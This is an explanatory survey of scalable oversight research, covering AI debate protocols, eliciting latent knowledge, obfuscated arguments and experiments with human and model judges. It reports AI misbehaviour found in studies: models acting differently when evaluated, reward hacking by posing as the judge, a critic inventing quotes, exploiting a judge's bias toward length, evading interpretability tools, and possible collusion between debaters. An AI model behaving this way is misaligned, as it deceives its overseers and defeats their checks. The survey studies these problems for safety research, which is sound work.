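# Making a model's knowledge readable for human judges in AI debate and oversight

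## Why a judge may need to see what a model knows

Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, is the area of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. It is needed because of how developers train large language models. A person picks the better of two answers from a model, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. This works as long as the person can tell good work from bad. When raters cannot follow a model's plans, proofs or programs, they can approve an answer even though the model contains information that counts against it.

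*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making highly capable AI safe, gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts, where a single contract runs to several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that it achieves what the client wanted, and training requires verdicts on a great many contracts. If a second AI searches the draft for faults, it has to show a person only a few lines, and the person still judges what the client wanted but has to decide only whether those lines defeat that purpose.

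The second AI may be wrong about those lines or misrepresent them. So the first AI can answer, the second can reply, and the exchange becomes a debate.

### The rules of debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the basic protocol. Two AI agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The judge may be told, for example, to favour the agent that "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win as often as possible. Neither agent is assigned the false side, so both may give the same answer if both expect to win with it. The debate provides a training signal, so developers who later use the trained model can take its opening answer without running a debate.

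Debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others, and they illustrate the reasoning with an example about prime numbers. Two agents, Alice and Bob, debate how many primes there are below one billion. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob points to that half, Alice has to split it again, and they repeat the process. One billion is about 2 to the power of 30, so after about thirty rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The judge has to do only about thirty subtractions and one primality test, instead of counting all the primes. If Alice had told the truth from the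 start, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

The full justification of an answer is a tree of all the points, counterpoints and replies that bear on it, and the tree is usually far too large for a person to read. A debate follows one branch. If both players are strong, the branch they choose is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two Go masters tells an amateur something about who is better. Irving and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let H be a judge limited to a polynomial amount of computing time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice wins on question q exactly when

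∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

or in words: she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until H rules for her. With polynomially many turns, such a judge can reach the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Working alone, the same judge can handle only the much more modest class P. But the theorem assumes perfect play, and so debaters with unlimited computing power. Experiments with real debaters and judges have given mixed results.

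According to the same paper, people tend to judge arguments by what they already believe, so a true but surprising premise may lose, and the judge needs something in the exchange that cannot be a lie, such as a genuine page of the contract. For example, two agents can argue forever about how a coin landed if nobody uncovers it.

### What the overseer should know

Such schemes aim for what Shah and colleagues call informed oversight. The danger they want to prevent is misalignment, which they define as harm that an AI system causes knowingly and against its developer's intent. An overseer could rule it out if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced its output and judged correctly, given that knowledge, whether to endorse the output. Nobody can yet do this for a whole system, so research on amplified oversight tries to do it for one output at a time.

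A language model breaks text into small pieces and passes each piece through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for that piece, called an activation. The numbers carry no labels, but researchers can often recover some of the information in them with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from an activation. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a factor behind an output counts as known to the system if a probe could in principle predict it from the activations, even when the system cannot put it into words. They compare this to a person's unconscious biases. Information the system had no access to does not count. If an AI jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral, it has made a mistake but is not misaligned.

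So a system may know much more than it says. Debate tries to close that gap by giving each agent an opponent, usually a copy of itself. If Alice leaves out the clause that ruins the contract, Bob, who has the same knowledge, gains by bringing it up. Argument alone may not be enough, for three reasons.

### Answers that look right to a person

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) showed in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why finding out what a model knows by training it to answer questions honestly is harder than it sounds. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds and could use but does not state.

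"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, called the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People look at the predicted footage and approve the actions that seem to keep the diamond safe. But some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. The predictor can forecast that footage only if its computation somehow represents the swap or the tampering, so the system contains information that people need but can't get from the footage.

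The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts the information in the predictor's computation into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers on every scene that people understand, so the training data don't favor one over the other. If the people who label the scenes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces the mistakes. The two give different answers only on scenes where the footage would fool a person, which are the scenes the reporter is needed for.

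Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since formalised the problem using diagrams that relate an agent's training environment to its own picture of the world. They too describe giving answers that people would rate as true, rather than honest answers, as a natural way for training to generalise. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved that if a model can detect signs that it is being evaluated, no finite set of behavioural tests can single out its hidden dispositions, because several different dispositions would produce the same results. He also built a small language model that complied whenever the evaluation was explicit but departed from that behaviour when the same intent was only implicit. This shows that such behaviour is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. He concludes that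 evaluators need some evidence besides inputs and outputs.

Christiano and colleagues consider whether debate could solve the problem with the reporter, assuming for the sake of argument that debate works as well as anyone could hope. People with honest AI assistants would then understand more scenes and could label harder ones. A reporter could still imitate the judgement of these better-informed people, and it would give wrong answers wherever the predictor relied on something that even they had not grasped. Christiano and colleagues think such cases are plausible, because gaining knowledge through training can take less compute than explaining it. They illustrate this with AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could explain why a given protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train than a stronger AlphaFold that only predicted the shape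 correctly.

This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they can describe one plausible system that defeats it, and they do not predict that ordinary training will usually produce a human simulator. Still, proposed fixes tend to fail this test. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which collect proposals from a public contest, include the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator would ignore that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage, so its answers vary with the state without revealing what the predictor knows.

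A newer approach, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, states the quality each time, and at deployment prompts the model for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This relies on the model extrapolating correctly to an evaluator better than any it met in training. The same paper reviews evidence that relevant knowledge is often present before a model reliably expresses it. Models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and probes have recovered information about truth from activations.

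### Errors that neither debater can find

The second reason comes from experiments in which people played the debaters. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates about physics problems in which the dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

An argument may have 100 steps, all of them necessary, of which exactly one is false. Suppose both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because they have a better argument for the opposite, but neither knows which step is false. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right. A judge who checks a step at random will find it correct 99 times out of 100. In a sound argument of the same length, the judge would find it correct every time, but the dishonest debater would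 insist that there must be a flaw somewhere. The two cases look nearly the same to the judge. Checking every step would distinguish them, but then the debate would save no work.

Such arguments are not hard to make, and Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. A debater defending a false claim F picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false and whose truth neither side knows. The debater then asserts both A and "if A then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on A. Each claim can be supported by two more in the same way, using a new statement B or C. Every round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one of them false, so seven rounds give 128 claims, each with a 1 in 128 chance of being the false one.

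Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography, using the very large number RSA-2048. A standard test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick a suitable size X and claim that there is no factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which would be able to find the factors. They do not think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest proof looks much more manageable than the dishonest one. They were more troubled by their physics arguments, where they saw no such giveaway. Honest arguments about physics also turned out to be long and fragile, with more than twenty claims made before most branches reached anything a layperson could check.

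The theorem about PSPACE doesn't help here, because it assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power and so would find the false step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

The best-developed reply changes the rules of the debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the two players different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice then has to choose one of Bob's probabilities and claim that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Alice therefore has to find a flaw in Bob's estimates, whereas the older protocol required Bob to find the flaw in her argument. If neither of them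 can find a flaw, Bob wins.

In the 100-step argument, Bob gives each step a 99 per cent probability of being true. Alice knows no better than he does which step is false, so she has no estimate to attack. Yet Bob's estimates are enough to undermine her conclusion. If the steps were independent and all 100 were necessary, her conclusion would have a probability of about 37 per cent.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover wins against any dishonest estimator if she can break the problem into subclaims that are solvable and stable. They also prove that an honest estimator, using a comparable amount of computation, wins on average against a dishonest prover, even when her argument is obfuscated. Stability, the most important assumption, means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not much affect whether the main claim holds. A chain of 100 indispensable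 steps is unstable, as the arithmetic above shows, and the protocol will reject it even when every step is true. A programmer who wants new code accepted would do better to supply many overlapping tests, so that the overall case still holds if there is some doubt about any single test.

Without stability, the judge misses some true conclusions but does not start accepting false ones. The theorems do not establish how often contracts or research plans allow a stable argument. The result also calls for some care because the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong. It defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and three of the authors found and repaired the error.

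*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol and a matching lower bound for debates that split a problem into subproblems. Whether such debates can solve a problem efficiently depends on a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which roughly measures how many separate groups of subanswers would each reverse the final answer if they were reversed. Bob no longer needs to know which of Alice's subanswers are wrong, only where the outcome is sensitive to them. The bound applies to protocols that can only query human judgement as a black box, so a protocol that used more of the structure of human judgement might do better. There is also a concern that, when debaters have limited computing power, finding a flawed subproblem may take far more work than creating it.

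### Conclusions without a short justification

Both difficulties so far concern arguments that somebody could write down. Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways of knowing something, which are reasoning step by step and learning from data and generalising. Debate is designed for the first, but much of what a neural network has learned is of the second kind, and Shah and colleagues list this kind of knowledge among the open problems of amplified oversight. A model may act on statistical patterns spread over a huge amount of data, or on concepts that have no compact description in ordinary language. Informed oversight has to take account of these patterns and concepts because they are still reasons for the model's output.

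In the contract example, a model that has absorbed the records of many thousands of lawsuits might have good grounds to expect a certain clause to fail in court, even though no single case proves it. In a debate, it can assert that clauses like this tend to fail, and its opponent can deny it. If the pattern is in neither the contract nor any passage short enough to quote, the judge has no way to check which debater is right.

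Barnes and Christiano point out that human experts can be justified in 90 per cent confidence far more often than they can write out, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. An expert's own reasoning may be short because it uses sophisticated concepts that the expert trusts from experience. In lay terms, the same reasoning becomes long, and a flaw is easy to miss in a long argument. So when there is no short justification, debaters tend to end up relying on long arguments, where obfuscation works. One proposed solution, imitative generalisation, is to search directly for knowledge in a form that people can read, and another is to look inside the network.

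### Bringing interpretability tools to the judge

In all the protocols above, the judge decides based on the debaters' messages. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks, and the idea that it could help an overseer is about as old as debate. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the researcher Evan Hubinger gave his interpretation of the views of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah hoped that developers would use interpretability tools to audit a model before release, and to give it feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer, the way a teacher asks students to show their work. He also imagined a "microscope AI", a model that takes no actions and whose internals people study to find out what it has learned about the world. Hubinger added that feedback on process could greatly help informed oversight, with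 a person and AI assistants inspecting the model together. His 2020 survey *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* included a version of debate with transparency tools.

Olah expected the concepts inside networks to become clearer as models improved, up to roughly human ability, and after that to stay crisp but become increasingly alien. Hubinger suspected that this would only be a problem for an unaided human, and that an overseer with AI help might keep up. The disagreement matters because a judge most needs help with systems beyond human ability.

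Shah and colleagues applied the idea to debate. They suggested that tools could mark the claims in a model's reasoning that it is least confident about, so that a rater knows which ones to question. They also suggested that each debater could use interpretability tools to argue that its opponent is lying or misleading the judge. In the contract case, Alice might insist that a clause is harmless, and Bob might present evidence from Alice's activations that she represents it as a trap. They offered these as future possibilities, since in 2025 they considered interpretability too immature for such uses.

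A human simulator can give the same answers as a direct translator while computing them differently, and a tool that examines the computation might distinguish the two. Such a tool could help even more with an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, even though neither can find the false step, so evidence of what Alice believes about her conclusion would expose her without anybody having to search the 100 steps. When knowledge has no short verbal justification, a tool might at least show the judge that the model has picked up a pattern, and which cases it groups together.

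Debate is a training method, so a model may learn to evade the tool. Suppose that Alice loses whenever the tool reports that she is lying. Training will then favour any change in her network that stops those reports. She could become honest, or her network could represent the same belief in a form that the tool does not detect. Olah and colleagues had already warned that a model optimised to look right in an interface may end up fooling the people who use it. Shah and colleagues therefore want these tools to withstand a fair amount of such pressure. They also note that once developers have trained against a tool, they can no longer trust it as an independent check on the finished model. The tools also need to be inexpensive to run, because training involves a great many debates, and to work across a wide range of subjects.

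### Coverage, faithfulness and usability

A readout is the number, label or sentence that an interpretability tool reports about an activation. Whether a readout or a debate transcript helps a judge depends on three things that can fail separately.

Coverage is whether a representation contains the knowledge relevant to the judge's question. A tool might accurately show that Alice's network is processing warranty law but be unable to express that clause 412 cancels the warranty. A judge should therefore not be reassured by seeing nothing alarming in its readouts. Coverage is hard to measure for the systems that matter most, because noticing that something is missing requires some independent idea of what the model knows.

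A representation is faithful if it matches what the model actually holds and uses. A model can hold information without using it. For example, a probe may find information about the warranty in an activation while the model's answer depends on something else. For this reason, Shah and colleagues place little confidence in methods that only find correlations. They place more in methods backed by causal tests, in which researchers change something inside the network and see whether its behaviour changes as their interpretation predicts, though even those results need careful interpretation.

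Usability is whether a judge decides more accurately with the representation than without it. To measure this, researchers can give similar questions to judges with and without the readout and count their correct verdicts. Judges' own impressions are a poor substitute, because a persuasive explanation can lead people to defer to the machine every time, and then the human adds nothing. The other two properties help a judge little on their own. A raw activation contains everything the network has computed at that point, and it is perfectly faithful because it is the computation itself, but to a judge it is several thousand unlabelled numbers.

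## Debates judged on the models' words alone

Most experiments on debate have tested usability by comparing judges who read a debate with judges who had other help or none. The judge in these experiments can rely only on the debaters' written arguments and, in some cases, passages from a document.

### Stories the judge could not read

The first language models to take part in debates did not know much more than the people judging them, so researchers had to create a gap in knowledge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did this with hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. The two debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. One debater had to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one, a change from the original rules of debate. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge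 did not help the judges, and before the debate nearly all of them considered the two answers about equally likely.

The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. A turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of certified quotes, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were word for word. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

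log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability given to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who was immediately certain and right would score 0, and one who stayed at even odds would score −1. The formula rewards honest probabilities, and the small charge for each round discouraged judges from asking for quotes until they had read the whole story.

The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong with equal probability, and the judge asks questions. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. Debates were also shorter and revealed less of the story (3.5 per cent, against 5.8 per cent in consultancies). Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant's claim is worth little without a supporting quote, whereas a debater's claim gains some credibility if the opponent cannot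 refute it.

The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. In 52 per cent of the consultancies they got wrong, judges had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46 per cent of the debates judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use something important. The difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy was only just statistically significant, and the two groups were not perfectly matched because the team added consultancy months after it began collecting debates. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were then right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted far less new material than people did and was poor at defending wrong answers.

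*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between language models clearly helped judges answer questions correctly. For each turn, the strongest debater wrote 16 arguments, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. A tool checked every quote against the story and marked it as verified only if it matched exactly. Human judges answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly with no help, 78 per cent with consultancy and 88 per cent with debate. For model judges, the figures were 48, 54 and 76 per cent.

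Selecting for persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, while the opposite was true of consultants. On this task, at least, lying was harder than refuting a lie, as the theory of debate requires.

But the benefit depended heavily on the quotes. Khan and colleagues ran further debates in which the debaters could argue but not quote, and the model judges became less accurate because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When the debaters could only quote, the judges did better than with quotes and arguments together. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in the main experiment because a mixture is more natural for people to read.

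A verified quote shows that a sentence is in the story, but not what the debater believes about the answer. Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence, and that a stronger model may have learned things in training that are hard to cite or verify with any tool. One example would be a pattern learned from thousands of lawsuits.

### When nothing is hidden

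A judge may have all the relevant documents and still be less able than the debaters to reason about them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters had an article the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and most of the judges were weaker models.

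Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine tasks. Whether it also led to more accurate verdicts than judges reached alone depended on the task. When an article was hidden from the judges, they did better after a debate than on their own, but not better than judges who had read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters a small advantage or none over answering alone.

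This suggests that much of the benefit in the story experiments came from showing the judge facts from a document. Two skilled debaters, each looking for passages that favour one answer, are likely to find most of the relevant ones. It is less clear that their arguments help a judge who has the facts but cannot work out what follows from them, which is closer to the position of a person supervising a very capable AI.

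Kenton and colleagues give two reasons for caution about this conclusion. Developers had trained the judge models mainly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may have been unfamiliar to them. The debaters had not been trained to debate either, and in theory, verdicts can be expected to be accurate only once training has made both sides strong.

They also point out that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so they ran versions in which a model chose which answer to defend. Judges accepted a lone consultant's choice as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second debater opposed the choice, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. This matters for training because a judge who approves every confident answer will reinforce the model's mistakes.

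Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ran similar debates with models at many levels of ability. The judge's performance rose with its general ability, while the debaters' performance stayed roughly constant. This is encouraging because it suggests that a good enough judge can resist very persuasive models. But they warn that two advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

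### What human judges gained from debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October, tested human judges with no special knowledge of the subject. Kenton and Engels had not used human judges, who may lack facts that the models learned in training. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. One pair differed on whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or was limited to exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of no more than 100 words. The copies had no private document, so their advantage over the judges was what the model already knew.

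Each participant chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. The study collected 507 human judgements across five arrangements. The main result comes from individuals who judged an ordinary debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant change. The accuracy of participants who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which was not significant.

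The 16-point rise is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below chance. Picking their second answers at random would have brought them to about 50 per cent. They did somewhat better than that, and better than the consultancy group, but were wrong more than two times in five. The statements came from the researchers themselves, and no specialists had checked them.

Carro and colleagues tested several ways to get more out of the same judges:

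- **Asking about a related claim.** Some participants read a debate on one claim and then judged another claim on the same topic. They scored 58.4 per cent, almost the same as the main group, which suggests that the debate changed their general picture of the subject. But this was not significantly better than chance.
- **Keeping only confident verdicts.** Among judges who had read debates, overall accuracy was 61.3 per cent. It was 75 per cent for verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6 per cent of the verdicts met that standard.
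- **Combining verdicts.** When the researchers pooled the verdicts of small groups and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

Model judges read the same debates with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, about what it would have scored by guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although this could have been chance. Three other commercial models hardly changed.

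In further tests, the researchers instructed model judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 then tended to move further towards whichever belief it was given. With a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent, and with a true one it rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to give it up if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that didn't change its answer may have been following the first instruction.

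Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. The model judges had probably seen most of the relevant facts in training, so their scores started high and had little room to improve. This agrees with the results on hidden stories and adds to them, because here the information came from what the debaters had learned, and some of it reached people without verified quotes.

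In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, a topic on which people already have strong opinions. GPT-4o served as debater and consultant, and could cite the reference sources it was given. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Much of the difference came from judges with mainstream views who started with the right answer. They abandoned it in 22.9 per cent of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6 per cent of debate sessions. For judges sceptical of mainstream views, debate had no statistically significant advantage over consultancy.

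### Useful critics and misleading rhetoric

A judge who has all the facts may still benefit from a critic who is better at finding mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer, another copy said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy comparison, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. This was a fairer test than the earlier ones because no model had to argue for a claim it thought was false.

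Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and had no effect in the other two. In those three pairs, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before.

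In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. The two failed pairs met neither condition, and their judges did much less checking of their own after reading a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a debate. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit with less computation.

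Earlier experiments may have disagreed partly because some critics were no better than the judge at telling whether an answer was right. A debate with such a critic has no extra knowledge to bring out.

People can also respond to how an argument sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote the arguments of either the true side or the false side to use one of four devices: early framing meant to colour what followed, greater length, logical fallacies, or professional-sounding jargon. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

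The devices moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the individual devices were similar, but none was statistically significant on its own.

This number comes from debates in which the researchers rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the fallacy or object to the jargon. They also kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges. The result therefore shows the effect of rhetoric that was selected because it worked and that nobody answered. In a real debate, the opponent would have a reason to answer. But training would also reward debaters for finding rhetorical devices that work on their judge, perhaps including some that an opponent cannot easily expose.

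### Training with debate

Most of these experiments had existing models argue without further training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves and found that judges became more accurate, as reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind asked whether debate could also prevent reward hacking, where a model learns to get higher scores by exploiting the judge's errors rather than doing better work.

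Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model learns from scores that another model gives it. The model solved each problem as Alice, then argued as Bob that Alice's answer was wrong. A weaker judge, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether Alice was right. Alice's reward was the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remainder. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

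When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her answers became less accurate. She learned to add comments to her solutions in which she posed as the judge or Bob. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete, and nearly all of them did later. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

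When training included Bob, the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without Bob and 77.3 per cent for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those last two figures, although the gap was small. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy then stayed near its peak. When nobody knows the correct answers, developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they cannot stop training at the right moment.

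Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques grew longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that a model will probably learn to exploit its judge in debate training unless developers restrict the players.

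Instructions to be honest had little effect. In one version, the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, but his reward still depended on Alice losing, and by the end of training he rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, Bob made up quotes from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply made this judge more reliable, although she too turned to capital letters and accusations. Kenton's team discuss a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, which also found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

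Debate may help a judge choose the right answer more often, but a debater's words are still an unreliable guide to what it knows, and the judge cannot simply trust any particular objection.

### Answers written to be checked

Another way to help a judge is to train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues did this with a prover-verifier game, repeatedly training a large model (the prover) to write solutions that a smaller model (the verifier) could evaluate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that the training also made the solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. Making solutions easier for a weak model to follow may therefore help hurried people too.

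Elasky and colleagues point out that this kind of training aims at readable reasoning rather than true conclusions, and readable reasoning can still support a false conclusion. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which a language model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Later work has tried to connect readability more closely to truth. Amit and colleagues (2025) trained "self-proving models" to convince a fixed verifier that questions the model about each answer. The designers specify the verifier by hand, and it must be able to reject false answers whatever the model says.

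A solution written for a reader need not describe how the model reached its answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, in what is called a chain of thought. This seems to be a more direct record of that process, and developers can catch a good deal of bad behaviour by monitoring it, especially on complex tasks that require several steps. But Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a chain of thought can leave out factors that influenced the answer.

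Khan's team and both of Kenton's teams let their debaters reason in private and showed the judge only the finished arguments. Showing the judge the private reasoning as well would be easy, but a debater trained with such a judge could learn to shape its reasoning to please the judge, just as it could learn to evade an interpretability tool.

There may also be a limit to what a model can write down. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability research, Claude has "a small, privileged set of representations" that it can report on, control and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing beneath them. If so, even an honest and careful account by the model would be incomplete. The finding does not establish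 how much of the automatic processing a judge would need to know about, since some of it may be as irrelevant to a verdict as how a witness's eyes work.

### Verification without transparency

A judge who can check a model's answer may not need to know anything about the model's thinking. For example, a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is true, whatever the model believed or intended when it wrote the proof. Zhang and colleagues extend this idea to checks by people, who sometimes make mistakes.

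In one example, a conference organiser wants to check a schedule written by a language model for conflicts. The organiser lists all the requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. In each round, the organiser picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If there are J requirements and at least one fails, each check has at least a 1 in J chance of finding a failure. The model's answers cannot lower this chance, because the model does not choose which requirement is checked.

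Let q be the largest possible chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, which here is 1 − 1/J. Let c be the smallest chance that the organiser performs a check correctly. Then a false claim passes each round with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser keeps a running score, M, which starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies M by 1/q̄, and the organiser rejects the schedule after a single failure. If the organiser is willing to accept a false claim with probability δ, they accept the schedule once M reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a 5 per cent risk.

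If the schedule has a conflict, then in each round M either grows by a factor of 1/q̄, with a probability of at most q̄, or drops to zero, so on average it does not grow. Since M also starts at 1 and never goes below zero, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This guarantee is stronger than any from experiments on debate. It holds for every false claim and every strategy the model might use, including strategies that adapt to the organiser's earlier questions.

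Random checking can require too many checks. With 20 requirements and an organiser who makes no mistakes, it takes 59 passed checks to get the risk down to 5 per cent, so checking all 20 once would be quicker. An argument with 100 steps, one of them false, would need 299 random checks. Random checking therefore does not by itself solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

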